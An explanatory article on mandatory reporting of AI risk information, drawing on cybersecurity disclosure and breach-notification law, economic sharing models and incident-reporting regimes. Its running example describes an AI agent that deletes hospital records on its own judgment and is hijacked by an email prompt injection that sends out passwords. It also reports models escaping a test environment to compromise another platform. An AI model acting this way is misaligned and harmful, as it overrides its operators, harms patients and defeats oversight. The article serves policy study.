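# Mandatory sharing of information about emerging AI risks, and its model in cybersecurity reporting law

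## What is to be shared, and why companies keep it back

Mandatory sharing of emerging risk information is a proposal in AI governance, and already the law in a few places. Anyone who learns that an AI system can cause, or has caused, serious harm must tell those who can act on the information. The duty falls mainly on the companies that develop AI, although some versions extend it to academics and outside testers. They usually report to a government office, and sometimes also to rival developers or the people who run whatever the system could damage. The model is cybersecurity law, which requires many companies to tell an authority when attackers break into their computers and, more recently, requires some manufacturers to report weaknesses in their products.

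The Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad US legal requirement for AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. Some states have passed narrower laws. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries from public documents and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

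The usual rationale for mandatory disclosure, given by the legal research institute LawAI, is that AI companies understand the technology and its risks far better than governments do and may be reluctant to disclose serious events. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the knowledge gap with early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, which did not address foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which products like ChatGPT run.

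### One agent, four kinds of information

Suppose a company builds an AI agent to maintain hospital computer networks. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Before release, the company's testers try the agent on a practice network, and it breaks into a server through a flaw that nobody knew about. Nothing has gone wrong, but the testers now have evidence that the agent can do something dangerous. Such evidence is called a *capability finding*.

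An outside researcher then discovers that instructions hidden in an ordinary email will make the agent send stored passwords to a stranger. This is a *vulnerability*, a weakness that someone could exploit.

The company sells the agent anyway. At one hospital it starts deleting patient records that it has classed as duplicates, and a technician who happens to be watching stops it. This is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. A month later the agent does the same at another hospital, where nobody is watching. The records are lost and surgeons postpone operations. The second event is an *incident*, one in which a system caused harm or broke a safety or security boundary. By this definition, an agent that gets out of its test environment has caused an incident even if nobody is hurt.

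*Emerging risk information* covers all four. The narrower terms vary in meaning across the literature. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents and use "issues" for the weaknesses that precede them. The World Internet Conference reserves "incident" for events with consequences such as injury, property loss or the infringement of rights. Each statute also sets its own definition.

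The distinctions matter because different people can use each kind of information. Only the developer can do much about the email trick, and perhaps not quickly. Wei and Heim point out that harmful behaviour in an AI model is probabilistic and harder to remove than a security hole, which engineers can patch. The capability finding is useful to people who may have nothing to do with AI, such as whoever maintains the software on that server. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an American early-warning system, describes a similar case, in which the government and the developer use a model's newly discovered hacking ability to defend critical infrastructure.

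### Who hears of it

Information of this kind can be reported confidentially, exchanged among peers, or published. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) helps distinguish the first two, which people often confuse. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.) *Incident reporting* is formal notice to an authority, triggered by an event. It is normally one-way and usually has a deadline. *Information sharing* is continuous, runs in several directions among companies, researchers and governments, and depends on trust. *Public disclosure* releases the information to everyone.

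A company can report an incident through more than one channel. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI told both the public and the European Union's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

Publishing the email trick before the developer has a remedy would show attackers how to use it. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, finders therefore first tell a government clearing house, which passes the serious reports to "defenders" (agencies and companies that can act on them). The public hears last, to give the defenders as much time as possible. This loosely follows a custom among security researchers, who warn a software maker privately and give it time to repair a flaw before they publish.

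Kolt and colleagues sort the information by recipient instead. Details of training methods and upcoming training runs would go only to government. Safety test results, incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities would also go to other developers and to independent experts with good security. They concede that the line between the two groups is not always clear. A new technique for making a model behave as intended is both a safety measure that rivals ought to know about and a trade secret. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports a similar idea from its workshop participants, with broad findings going to the public and detailed scenarios to trusted technical bodies.

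Confidentiality also has a drawback, because outsiders cannot check the information that companies withhold. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, observed that much of the knowledge of harms from AI came from academics and journalists with limited access to the systems.

### Before the harm or after it

Most existing law requires a report only after an incident. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and found that mandatory reports generally concern severe harm, such as a death or a serious injury, while schemes for near misses tend to be voluntary. Similarly, under most cybersecurity reporting law, a breach or an attack triggers the duty to report. Under a law like that, the company in the example would have to report the lost records in the south, but not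 the practice network, the email trick or the lucky technician.

The AI proposals extend to those earlier warnings. They include capability findings because people can prepare for a danger only before it strikes. They include near misses mostly because a regulator that hears only of disasters has very few cases to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as frequent as harmful events. These figures come from medicine, though, and the ratio for AI may be quite different.

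The Frontier Model Forum objects to setting the *reporting threshold*, the test an event must meet before the duty applies, this low. Its brief argues that voluntary channels are better suited to near misses and other early signs, that broad definitions would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that companies will tell one another less if joining a sharing group can create a legal duty to report. The Forum's members are the companies that would carry the duty, so they have a stake in the outcome. But *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which favours stronger reporting requirements, also warns that vague definitions would cause both too many reports, from companies afraid of being punished for silence, and too few, from companies unsure whether legal protection covers what they send. I think this is a reason to write the threshold carefully, but whether near misses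 can be left to voluntary reporting depends on how willing companies are to share them.

### The arithmetic of silence

Kolt and colleagues give four reasons why a developer might withhold information. A report may reveal intellectual property to competitors, damage the company's reputation, or supply evidence for a lawsuit, and the company has no assurance that its competitors will share similar information. Sharing the technician's story, for instance, would help every other firm that sells agents to hospitals and hurt only the firm that shared it. Avin and colleagues call this "a classic collective action problem".

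A small example shows how it works. There are five developers, and each knows of one danger. Telling the others costs a developer 3, in legal risk, embarrassment and lost advantage, and brings each of the other four a benefit of 2. One act of sharing therefore yields 8 for a cost of 3, and the group gains 5. If all five share, each receives 8 and pays 3, and the group is better off by 25. Here is what a single developer faces:

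| Number of the other four that share | Its result if it shares | Its result if it keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 |

In every row, a developer's result is 3 higher if it stays silent. A developer that cares only about its own result will therefore stay silent whatever it expects the others to do. All five reason this way, so the group ends up with nothing.

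A fine of more than 3 for silence would make sharing the better choice, provided that someone can detect the silence and enforce the fine. A *safe harbour*, a legal promise that nobody will use a report against the company that made it, can reduce the 3 that a developer loses by sharing, but even if that loss fell to zero, the developer would gain nothing by sharing. Kolt and colleagues also propose reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. Every figure in the right-hand column then becomes 0, and a developer does better by sharing as soon as two others share. Nobody wants to go first, however, so universal silence remains a stable outcome. They also suggest a deposit that developers pay on joining and recover gradually through honest participation, which would help with this problem.

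The example leaves out the fact that real developers deal with one another repeatedly. If the others would permanently cut off a company that stayed silent, that company would gain 8 instead of 5 once and then lose 5 in every later round, so it would do better to share when the chance of each further round is above three in eight. This deterrent works only if the others notice the silence. An outsider may hear of lost hospital records, but will probably never hear of a result on a practice network. The example also leaves out leaks, which increase a company's losses from sharing, and any goodwill a company gains from customers by being open. It treats five unequal companies as equals and excludes benefits to anyone outside the group, such as the patients.

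### When rivals do share

Economists studied the same problem in computer security two decades ago. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each spend money to protect their data. Firm 1 chooses its spending *x*₁ to minimise

*P*(*x*₁, *θ*₂*x*₂) · *L*₁ + *x*₁

where *L*₁ is its loss from a breach, *P* is the probability of one, and *θ*₂ is the fraction of firm 2's security knowledge that firm 2 passes on. Spending by either firm lowers *P*, with diminishing returns.

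In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of knowledge from the other firm protects as well as a dollar of a firm's own spending. If each firm would spend $10 on its own and must share half of what it knows, each spends about $6.70, receives about $3.30 worth of knowledge, and is as safe as before for two-thirds of the money. In the general version, security can rise or fall. It falls if firms cut their own budgets by more than the shared knowledge makes up for. Gordon and colleagues prove that the firms' total costs, including breaches, still fall as long as someone enforces the sharing at no cost.

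If the firms can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything. This is so even though the model includes no costs of sharing, such as lawsuits or bad headlines, and neither firm profits from the other's breaches. The firms still withhold information because when firm 1 shares more, firm 2 spends less on security and has less to pass back. In the example above, a firm that received half of its partner's knowledge and gave none would need to spend only 5. Evidence from the time also suggested that companies shared little. In a 2002 survey cited in the paper, about 48% of respondents said their company told no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told one of the industry sharing centres that the US government had promoted. The paper describes such data as largely anecdotal.

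Even when sharing is mandatory, each firm in this model spends less on security than would be best for the two together, because it can rely on the other's work. Kolt and colleagues raise a related worry that requiring AI developers to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some from testing rigorously, since a company that never put its agent on the practice network would have no capability finding to report.

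Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, came to a more hopeful result by adding customers. Two firms sell competing products. They first choose their security spending *t* and their level of sharing *s*, then set prices. Demand for firm 1's product shifts by

*t*₁ − *αt*₂ + *d t*₂*s*₂ − *g*(*s*₁, *s*₂)

The term with *d* represents the confidence that customers gain in firm 1 because firm 2 shares what it knows. The last term, *g*, is the cost of leaks, which rises at an increasing rate as firm 1 reveals more. Leaks had real costs in 2003, when a security company broke with CERT, the US government-sponsored centre for reports of software flaws, claiming that CERT had passed the company's findings to third parties. That year, a hacker also intercepted CERT documents and posted details of a flaw in a Sun Microsystems package to a public mailing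 list.

When *d* is positive and leaks are not too costly at first, the firms share some information, but never all of it. Firm 1's sharing makes firm 2's product more attractive, so firm 2 raises its price, which lets firm 1 raise its own. Because sharing weakens price competition in this way, the firms share more when their products are close substitutes. Larger firms also share more, and both firms share more when one commits publicly before the other. If *d* is negative, they share nothing. The incentive to share also weakens when security costs grow with sales, because shared knowledge then lowers the rival's costs and leads it to compete harder on price. Even when the firms do share, they share less than would maximise their joint profit. The best amount for firms and customers together is higher still.

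Frontier developers, the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, are large and sell similar products, two conditions that favour sharing under the model. It is less clear that condition *d* holds, because news that one company's agent nearly erased a hospital's records might reassure buyers that the industry is learning, or might put them off such agents altogether. Wei and Heim expect competition to inhibit voluntary reporting in AI, and note that developers have been reluctant to reveal even their training data.

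Companies do share some information. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, for use only in safety and security work. The Forum reports that the exchange has led to concrete improvements but gives no figures. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot. Governments did not, though the Forum is exploring ways to include them. In both economic models, the firms that receive a warning are the ones that could lose from a breach. But with the hospital agent, much of the loss falls on patients, and an agreement among developers gives neither patients nor their hospitals any right to be told of the danger.

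## Voluntary sharing and public breach notices in cybersecurity, from 1988

On 2 November 1988 a graduate student at Cornell released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that within hours the worm had hit about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 connected machines. Researchers at MIT, Berkeley and Utah each worked out part of how it operated, but nobody had the job of putting the parts together, and the worm had crippled the network the researchers normally used to talk. Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security* reports that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. Two computer scientists at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended up checking the repairs that came in and passing them on.

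University experts cleared the worm from most sites within two days, and it did no permanent damage. But the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, warned that a few changes to the program could have made it far more destructive. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) lists the weaknesses the worm exposed, including the lack of a central point for internet security and the difficulty of developing and distributing fixes. Within a week of the attack, the DARPA scientists, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, had recommended a permanent response team. On 14 November, a federally funded institute at Carnegie Mellon University opened one, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT).

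CERT could not make anyone report. Scherlis recalls that its founders wanted a place where institutions could safely share information they would not want to publish. The founders also expected other teams to form, and Scherlis thinks this was for the best, because nobody would have trusted a single team enough. In 1990 the teams set up an international forum, FIRST, to exchange information. It grew to 313 teams in 68 countries.

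### How finders and makers handle a software flaw

The part of CERT now called the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has managed the release of information about software flaws since 1988, according to Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017) in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Publishing a flaw early helps attackers, but if the researcher who found it tells nobody, users keep running software that someone else may already know how to break into.

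Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual compromise. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes the roles and phases, which fit the hospital agent that broke into a practice server through an unknown flaw:

1. The AI company's testers are the *finders*. They write up the flaw in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it.
2. They report it privately to the *vendor*, the company that makes the server software. If the vendor does not answer, or if the flaw affects many vendors, they can bring in a *coordinator* such as CERT/CC.
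3. The vendor checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is compared with other reports.
4. The vendor writes and tests a repair. Everyone involved keeps the flaw secret in the meantime, under an agreed *embargo*.
5. The vendor, the finders and any coordinator publish the flaw and the repair.
6. Hospitals and other users install the repair. Those that are slow to do so are now in more danger than before, since attackers can read the announcement too.

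CERT/CC has traditionally allowed 45 days before publishing a flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days a common standard. Complicated flaws and flaws in components built into many companies' products take longer to repair. But CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as the embargo lengthens and more parties join. Someone else may also find the flaw independently. Active attacks using the flaw are usually a strong reason to publish sooner.

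The process began as a custom, but some governments now require manufacturers to report certain weaknesses. Someone who finds a flaw can always stay silent or sell the information. Vendors have a stronger reason to cooperate, because the finder may publish the flaw even if no repair is ready. That pressure is absent when a company finds a weakness in its own product and no outsider knows about it. AI developers are often in this position, since much of what they know about their models' dangers comes from their own tests.

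### Sharing within an industry

In May 1998 President Clinton signed a directive on protecting critical infrastructure, such as banking, electricity and telecommunications, most of which private companies owned. It encouraged the owners to set up a centre for exchanging warnings with one another and with the government. Individual industries instead formed their own Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, beginning with financial services in 1999. Unlike CERT, which served everyone on the internet, each of these centres served its own industry. The US government's 2025 proposal for a centre for sharing information about AI is based on this model.

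The centre's members are mostly companies in one industry, which typically pay a fee based on their size. If a bank notices that someone is sending its staff fake invoices that install a password-stealing program, it can send the centre the sender's address, a copy of the program and a note on how it blocked the attack. The centre's analysts can remove the bank's name, compare the report with others and warn the other members, who can then block the address before the invoices reach them. Labels based on traffic light colours show who may see a message. Red limits it to the people in the original exchange, while green allows recipients to share it within their wider professional community.

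These centres did not solve the warning problem quickly. In May 2000, after the ILOVEYOU virus had spread around the world by email, Brock told a Senate subcommittee on financial institutions that the episode had shown a need for better alerts and coordination (*Critical Infrastructure Protection*, 2000). The survey cited by Gordon and colleagues suggests that few companies were reporting to the centres even in 2002.

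Some members receive far more than they give, sometimes because they have little to share. A large bank pays people to watch its networks day and night, so it sees new attacks early and can report them. A small credit union with one technician may not notice an attack at all, so it could use the centre's information for years without withholding any of its own. But the other members can't tell it apart from a large bank that hides its incidents for fear of publicity.

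Requiring members to contribute would deal with the second bank. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a sharing group made up mainly of security companies, requires its members to submit threat data regularly. This suits firms whose business is collecting such data. In banking, the same rule would shut out the credit union, which needs the warnings most. Kolt and colleagues' proposal that AI developers should receive information only if they contribute some would likewise shut out small developers that do little testing.

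### California makes companies tell their customers

CERT and the sharing centres passed information among professionals. Customers whose records had been stolen usually found out only if the company chose to tell them. In July 2003, a California law took effect that was the first of its kind in the United States. It required businesses and state agencies to tell people promptly when a security breach exposed personal information that a thief could use to impersonate them.

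Joe Simitian, one of the legislators behind the law, gave it two purposes. People who knew of a breach could protect themselves, for instance by alerting their bank or blocking new credit in their name. Organisations that held personal data would have a reason to guard it better, since a breach would now cost them money and embarrass them.

The duty to notify depended on where the customer lived. A shop in Oregon that lost the records of Californians had to notify them under California's law. Other states soon copied the law. By the end of 2009, 45 states had one, and by 2018 all 50 did. The threshold for notice varied by state. At least 25 states required a notice whenever an unauthorised person had probably obtained the data, while others required one only if harm to the customer was likely. Maximum civil penalties, where the law set any, ranged from $10,000 in Arizona to $500,000 in Florida.

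### Did the notices reduce identity theft?

Because the states adopted their laws at different times, researchers could compare those that had one with those that did not yet. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used complaints of identity theft that consumers made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. In a working-paper version, Romanosky and colleagues describe the design. They divided the eight years into 16 half-years, which gave 800 observations for the 50 states, and estimated

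ln *T*ₛₜ = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · *Law*ₛₜ + *controls*ₛₜ + *θ*ₛ + *λ*ₜ + *ε*ₛₜ

*T* is the number of complaints in state *s* during half-year *t*, and *Law* is 1 if the state had a notification law in force and 0 otherwise. *θ* accounts for lasting differences between states, and *λ* accounts for changes that affected the whole country. The controls include income, unemployment, population, other kinds of fraud and related credit laws, and *ε* is the unexplained variation. *β*₁ is the approximate proportional change in identity theft associated with the law.

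The published estimate is a fall of 6.1%. The working paper estimated 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%. At an average of $6,383 stolen per victim, that would save about $87 million a year, with a range of $25 million to $150 million.

The comparison would be misleading if states had passed laws because identity theft was already rising sharply there. Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft passed laws sooner. They also quote Simitian, who attributed the California law's passage to accidents that included "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures".

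Romanosky and colleagues describe the fall as one in identity theft caused by data breaches, but *T* counts all identity theft, including cases that began with a stolen wallet. If breaches cause 30% of all cases, the highest share that the working paper gives for known thefts, and the laws affect no others, a 5.7% fall in the total means that breach-related theft fell by about 19%. That is a large effect to expect from notification letters, because many recipients do not act on them. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring, and in another study 44% of identity theft victims had ignored their breach notices.

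The estimate also roughly tripled between versions, so it deserves some caution. An early version, with data to 2007, put the reduction at only about 2%, as Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, and this was not distinguishable from zero. When a trade publication announced that the laws did not reduce identity theft, Shostack + Friends Blog's *Please read more carefully* (2008) rightly objected that failing to detect an effect does not prove there is none. In the working paper, the effect is also clear 12 months after adoption but not at 6 or 18 months, and strict laws do no better than lenient ones.

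As for the second purpose, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) says that reputational damage and lawsuits should push companies to improve their security. Neither pressure is necessarily severe. Romanosky and colleagues mention the retailer TJ Maxx, which put the cost of a breach involving 47 million customer records at $178 million. A year later, its quarterly profits were up 47%.

Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, later found no fall in the number or size of breaches under these laws, and no longer-term fall in the misuse of data. They consider these estimates precise enough to rule out a meaningful effect. The finding on breach numbers is hard to interpret because the laws also reveal breaches that companies would once have hidden, so the count might not fall even if breaches became rarer. Better reporting does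 not explain the finding on misuse, which directly conflicts with the earlier study.

Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, questioned the assumption in much of this research that states with and without a law would otherwise have followed parallel trends. They found that the trends were not parallel. Using a different statistical model and data from 2005 to 2017, they still found that the laws slightly reduced identity theft. They also estimated that known breaches rose by about 28% when a state's attorney general received the notices and published them. The security community therefore at least learned more about what was going wrong when notices were published.

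*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) is probably the most useful study for anyone drafting a reporting duty, because it examines the laws' provisions separately. It compares states that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states that had similar earlier records, and measures how far the adopters then diverged from that mix.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
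|---|---|
| Company must also notify a state regulator | about −10% |
| Duty also covers encrypted data | about −10% |
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −3% to −5% |
| Victims may sue | −3% to −5% |
| Company must give notice even when it judges the risk of harm low | about +5% |

Regulators can investigate a breach and recover money for its victims, but someone who receives a letter can do little more than watch their bank account. That may explain the first result, and it favours giving AI reports to an authority that can act on them. The last result gives some support to the Frontier Model Forum's argument against low thresholds, because people who receive too many notices may stop reading them, as critics of the laws predicted. But the data are complaints, and a letter may prompt someone to notice and report a theft that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, so part of the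 5% may not be additional crime.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress kept the sharing of warnings between companies voluntary and tried to make it safer. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers two kinds of information. *Cyber threat indicators* are details that help others recognise an attack or a weakness, such as the address that sent the fake invoices or a description of the flaw an intruder used. *Defensive measures* are techniques for stopping an attack, such as a filter that blocks the invoices. Before sharing either, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

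A company that follows these rules gets a safe harbour. Nobody can successfully sue it for sharing the information, and competitors can exchange warnings without breaking antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between rivals. The protection applies whether companies share with the federal government or with each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The Act also exempts information shared with the government from public records requests, so a journalist or a rival cannot obtain a company's warning that way.

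The protection covers only the act of sharing, not the underlying event. A bank that warns others about the fake invoices is protected from lawsuits over the warning, but its customers can still sue over money they lost. The Act also doesn't reward companies for sharing. Like the safe harbour in the example of the five AI developers, it reduces the legal risk of sharing without penalising companies that stay silent.

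Congress authorized the Act for ten years, and it expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since renewed it through short extensions attached to government spending bills, with gaps in between. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two lapses, while Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, writes of "a handful". A stopgap bill in September 2026 moved the expiry date to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). On 8 December the House introduced another spending bill, running to 19 March 2027, that would extend the Act again.

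The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 to extend the Act to 2035, and the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a renewal of several years. In November 2026 a coalition of 35 industry groups also called for renewal, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*. The coalition wanted Congress to include a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill, as Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*.

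Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a long extension of the Act. He wants to add an amendment that would bar the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the Act with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials and angered Paul by its dealings with social media companies. The dispute therefore has little to do with whether sharing threat information works. It may end in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Maggie Hassan, a co-sponsor of a ten-year extension, is expected to lead the committee.

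Companies did not stop sharing in the meantime. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. This is one person's impression, and his members were already used to sharing and had a contractual reason to continue. The gaps were also temporary, and the Act had so much support that companies could reasonably expect Congress to renew it. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the protection ended for good.

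Even so, temporary protection leaves companies with a legal risk. A business that shared a warning during a lapse did so without the Act's protection and could not be sure of getting it later, although one of Peters's bills would have restored it retroactively. Established members of a sharing group might accept that risk for a few weeks, but a company deciding whether to join has a reason to wait. Most AI developers would still be deciding, since their sharing arrangements are new.

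They would also have to work out whether the Act covers their information. Daniel believes that its existing definitions could stretch to much of what companies need to share about AI, but wants Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on a rival model's outputs. Findings about a model's capabilities are even less clearly covered. The hospital agent's developer could probably share the flaw in the practice server as a cyber threat indicator, but it is less clear that the Act would protect a broader warning that the agent had learned to find such flaws by itself.

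## Compulsory cyber incident reports, 2016 to 2026

While Congress was making voluntary sharing safer with the 2015 Act, the European Union was preparing to make some reports compulsory. In July 2016 it adopted the NIS Directive, named after the "network and information systems" it covers. Organisations that run essential services, such as power companies, railways and hospitals, had to tell a national authority about any incident that significantly disrupted the service. This applied whatever the cause, so a power cut that shut down a hospital's computers counted as much as an attack.

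In the United States, reporting stayed voluntary in most industries until the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks changed opinion in Congress (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026).

In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to network management software made by SolarWinds, a Texas company. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the intruders then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The government found out in December because one of the victims, the security company FireEye, chose to disclose the attack, though no general law required it to.

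Colonial Pipeline carries almost half the fuel used on the East Coast. In May 2021 criminals attacked the company with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid about $4.4 million. It told the FBI, but the acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told senators that the company had not contacted his agency, which is supposed to warn other operators.

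CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) quotes a Senate committee's complaint that "no one U.S. Government agency has visibility into all cyber-attacks" on the country's critical infrastructure. Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

The Colonial Pipeline and SolarWinds attacks call for different reporting thresholds. Colonial Pipeline stopped delivering fuel, so a rule like NIS, which applies when service is interrupted, would have required a report. It would not have required one for SolarWinds, because the intruders were spying and took care to interrupt nothing.

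### The main regimes

Five sets of rules matter most for a company operating in both the EU and the United States. One is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Another comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets.

| Rules | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | First recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS, 2016 | Operators of essential services and some online services | Significant impact on the service | "Without undue delay" | National authority or response team |
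| GDPR, applied from 2018 | Any organisation that controls personal data | Loss, theft or exposure of the data, unless risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware | Data protection authority |
| NIS2, 2022 | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | Incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable harm to others | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report a month later | National authority or response team |
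| CIRCIA, 2022, awaiting its final rule | Critical infrastructure organisations, as CISA defines them | Substantial cyber incident, or payment of a ransom | 72 hours after reasonably believing it happened; 24 hours after paying | CISA |
| SEC rule, 2023 | Companies listed in the United States | Incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it matters | The public |

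NIS2 replaced NIS in October 2024. It covers more industries and lowers the threshold for mandatory reporting by including incidents that *could* cause severe disruption. Reporting near misses is still voluntary.

CISA's proposed rule for CIRCIA also covers more than interrupted service. An incident is "substantial" if it causes a serious loss of data or of access to it, endangers the safety of operations, or stops the organisation from doing business. It is also substantial if someone gets in through a compromised supplier, even if nothing breaks, which would have covered SolarWinds. The proposal excludes break-ins the owner requested, such as security tests.

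The laws also differ in how they protect organisations that report. Under both NIS directives, reporting must not increase an organisation's liability. For the most critical organisations, NIS2 requires countries to set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR allows fines on the same scale for failing to report a breach but has no general safe harbour, so a report may lead to an investigation into how well the organisation protected its data.

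CIRCIA relies less on fines. Jaikaran (2024) explains in *CIRCIA* that, under the proposal, regulators cannot base an enforcement action on a report, litigants cannot use it in court, and nobody can get it through a public records request. If CISA hears of an unreported incident, perhaps from the press, it first asks the organisation for information. It can then issue a subpoena and, if the organisation ignores that, refer the case to the Justice Department. Prosecutors and regulators may use information handed over under subpoena, which would have been protected if the organisation had reported it on time.

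This safe harbour is narrow, like the one in the 2015 Act. It does not cover the underlying incident, as Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks noted in an interview for *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026). The SEC rule gives even less protection, since its purpose is to inform investors, who may respond by selling their shares or suing.

### One attack on a hospital group

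A hypothetical hospital group is listed in New York and runs large hospitals in Ohio and Belgium. This example assumes that CIRCIA is in force as CISA proposed it. At 6 a.m. Brussels time on a Monday, staff in both countries find that ransomware has locked the patient records, and the hospitals start cancelling operations. Managers realise at once that the incident is serious, and investigators soon find that the attackers have also copied the records. On Tuesday afternoon the group decides that the attack matters to investors, and on Friday at 10 a.m. it pays the ransom.

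| Due | Report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 6 a.m. | NIS2 early warning | Belgium's cybersecurity centre |
| Thursday, 6 a.m. | NIS2 notification, with a first assessment | Belgium's cybersecurity centre |
| Thursday, 6 a.m. | GDPR breach notification | Belgium's data protection authority |
| Thursday, 6 a.m. | CIRCIA incident report | CISA |
| Saturday, 10 a.m. | CIRCIA report of the ransom payment | CISA |
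| The next Monday | SEC filing | Investors and everyone else |
| A month after the NIS2 notification | NIS2 final report | Belgium's cybersecurity centre |
| Without undue delay | GDPR notices | Belgian patients |
| Within 60 days | Health privacy notices | The US health department and American patients |

The group must send six reports to four recipients in just over a week, before it has told most of its patients. State breach laws may require more. The group must also keep sending CISA important new information until the incident is over, and preserve its logs and its messages with the attackers for at least two years.

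Three of the reports are due at the same time only because the managers recognised everything at once. In a real attack, they might know on Monday that the computers are down but not learn until Wednesday that someone has copied data. The SEC's deadline is the most flexible because it runs from when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, though the company must decide without unreasonable delay.

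The reports also serve different purposes. CISA wants technical details, such as samples of the malicious software and the weakness that let the attackers in, because other hospitals can use them to defend themselves. The Belgian data authority needs to know whose records are missing, and investors need to know what the attack will cost. Attackers can read the SEC filing once it is public. The SEC therefore lets the company leave out technical details that would get in the way of its recovery, and the attorney general can delay publication if it would endanger national security or public safety.

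The case of the AI agent from the first section, which deleted patient records that it took for duplicates, fits these rules less well. In Belgium, the hospital would have to report the lost records under the GDPR, which covers accidental loss, and probably under NIS2 because surgery was postponed. The duty is less clear in Ohio, because CISA's proposal defines a cyber incident as something that happens "without lawful authority", and the hospital itself had given the agent access to the records. Any duty to report falls mainly on the hospital, although the developer is the one that could warn every other customer.

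### Attempts to merge the reports

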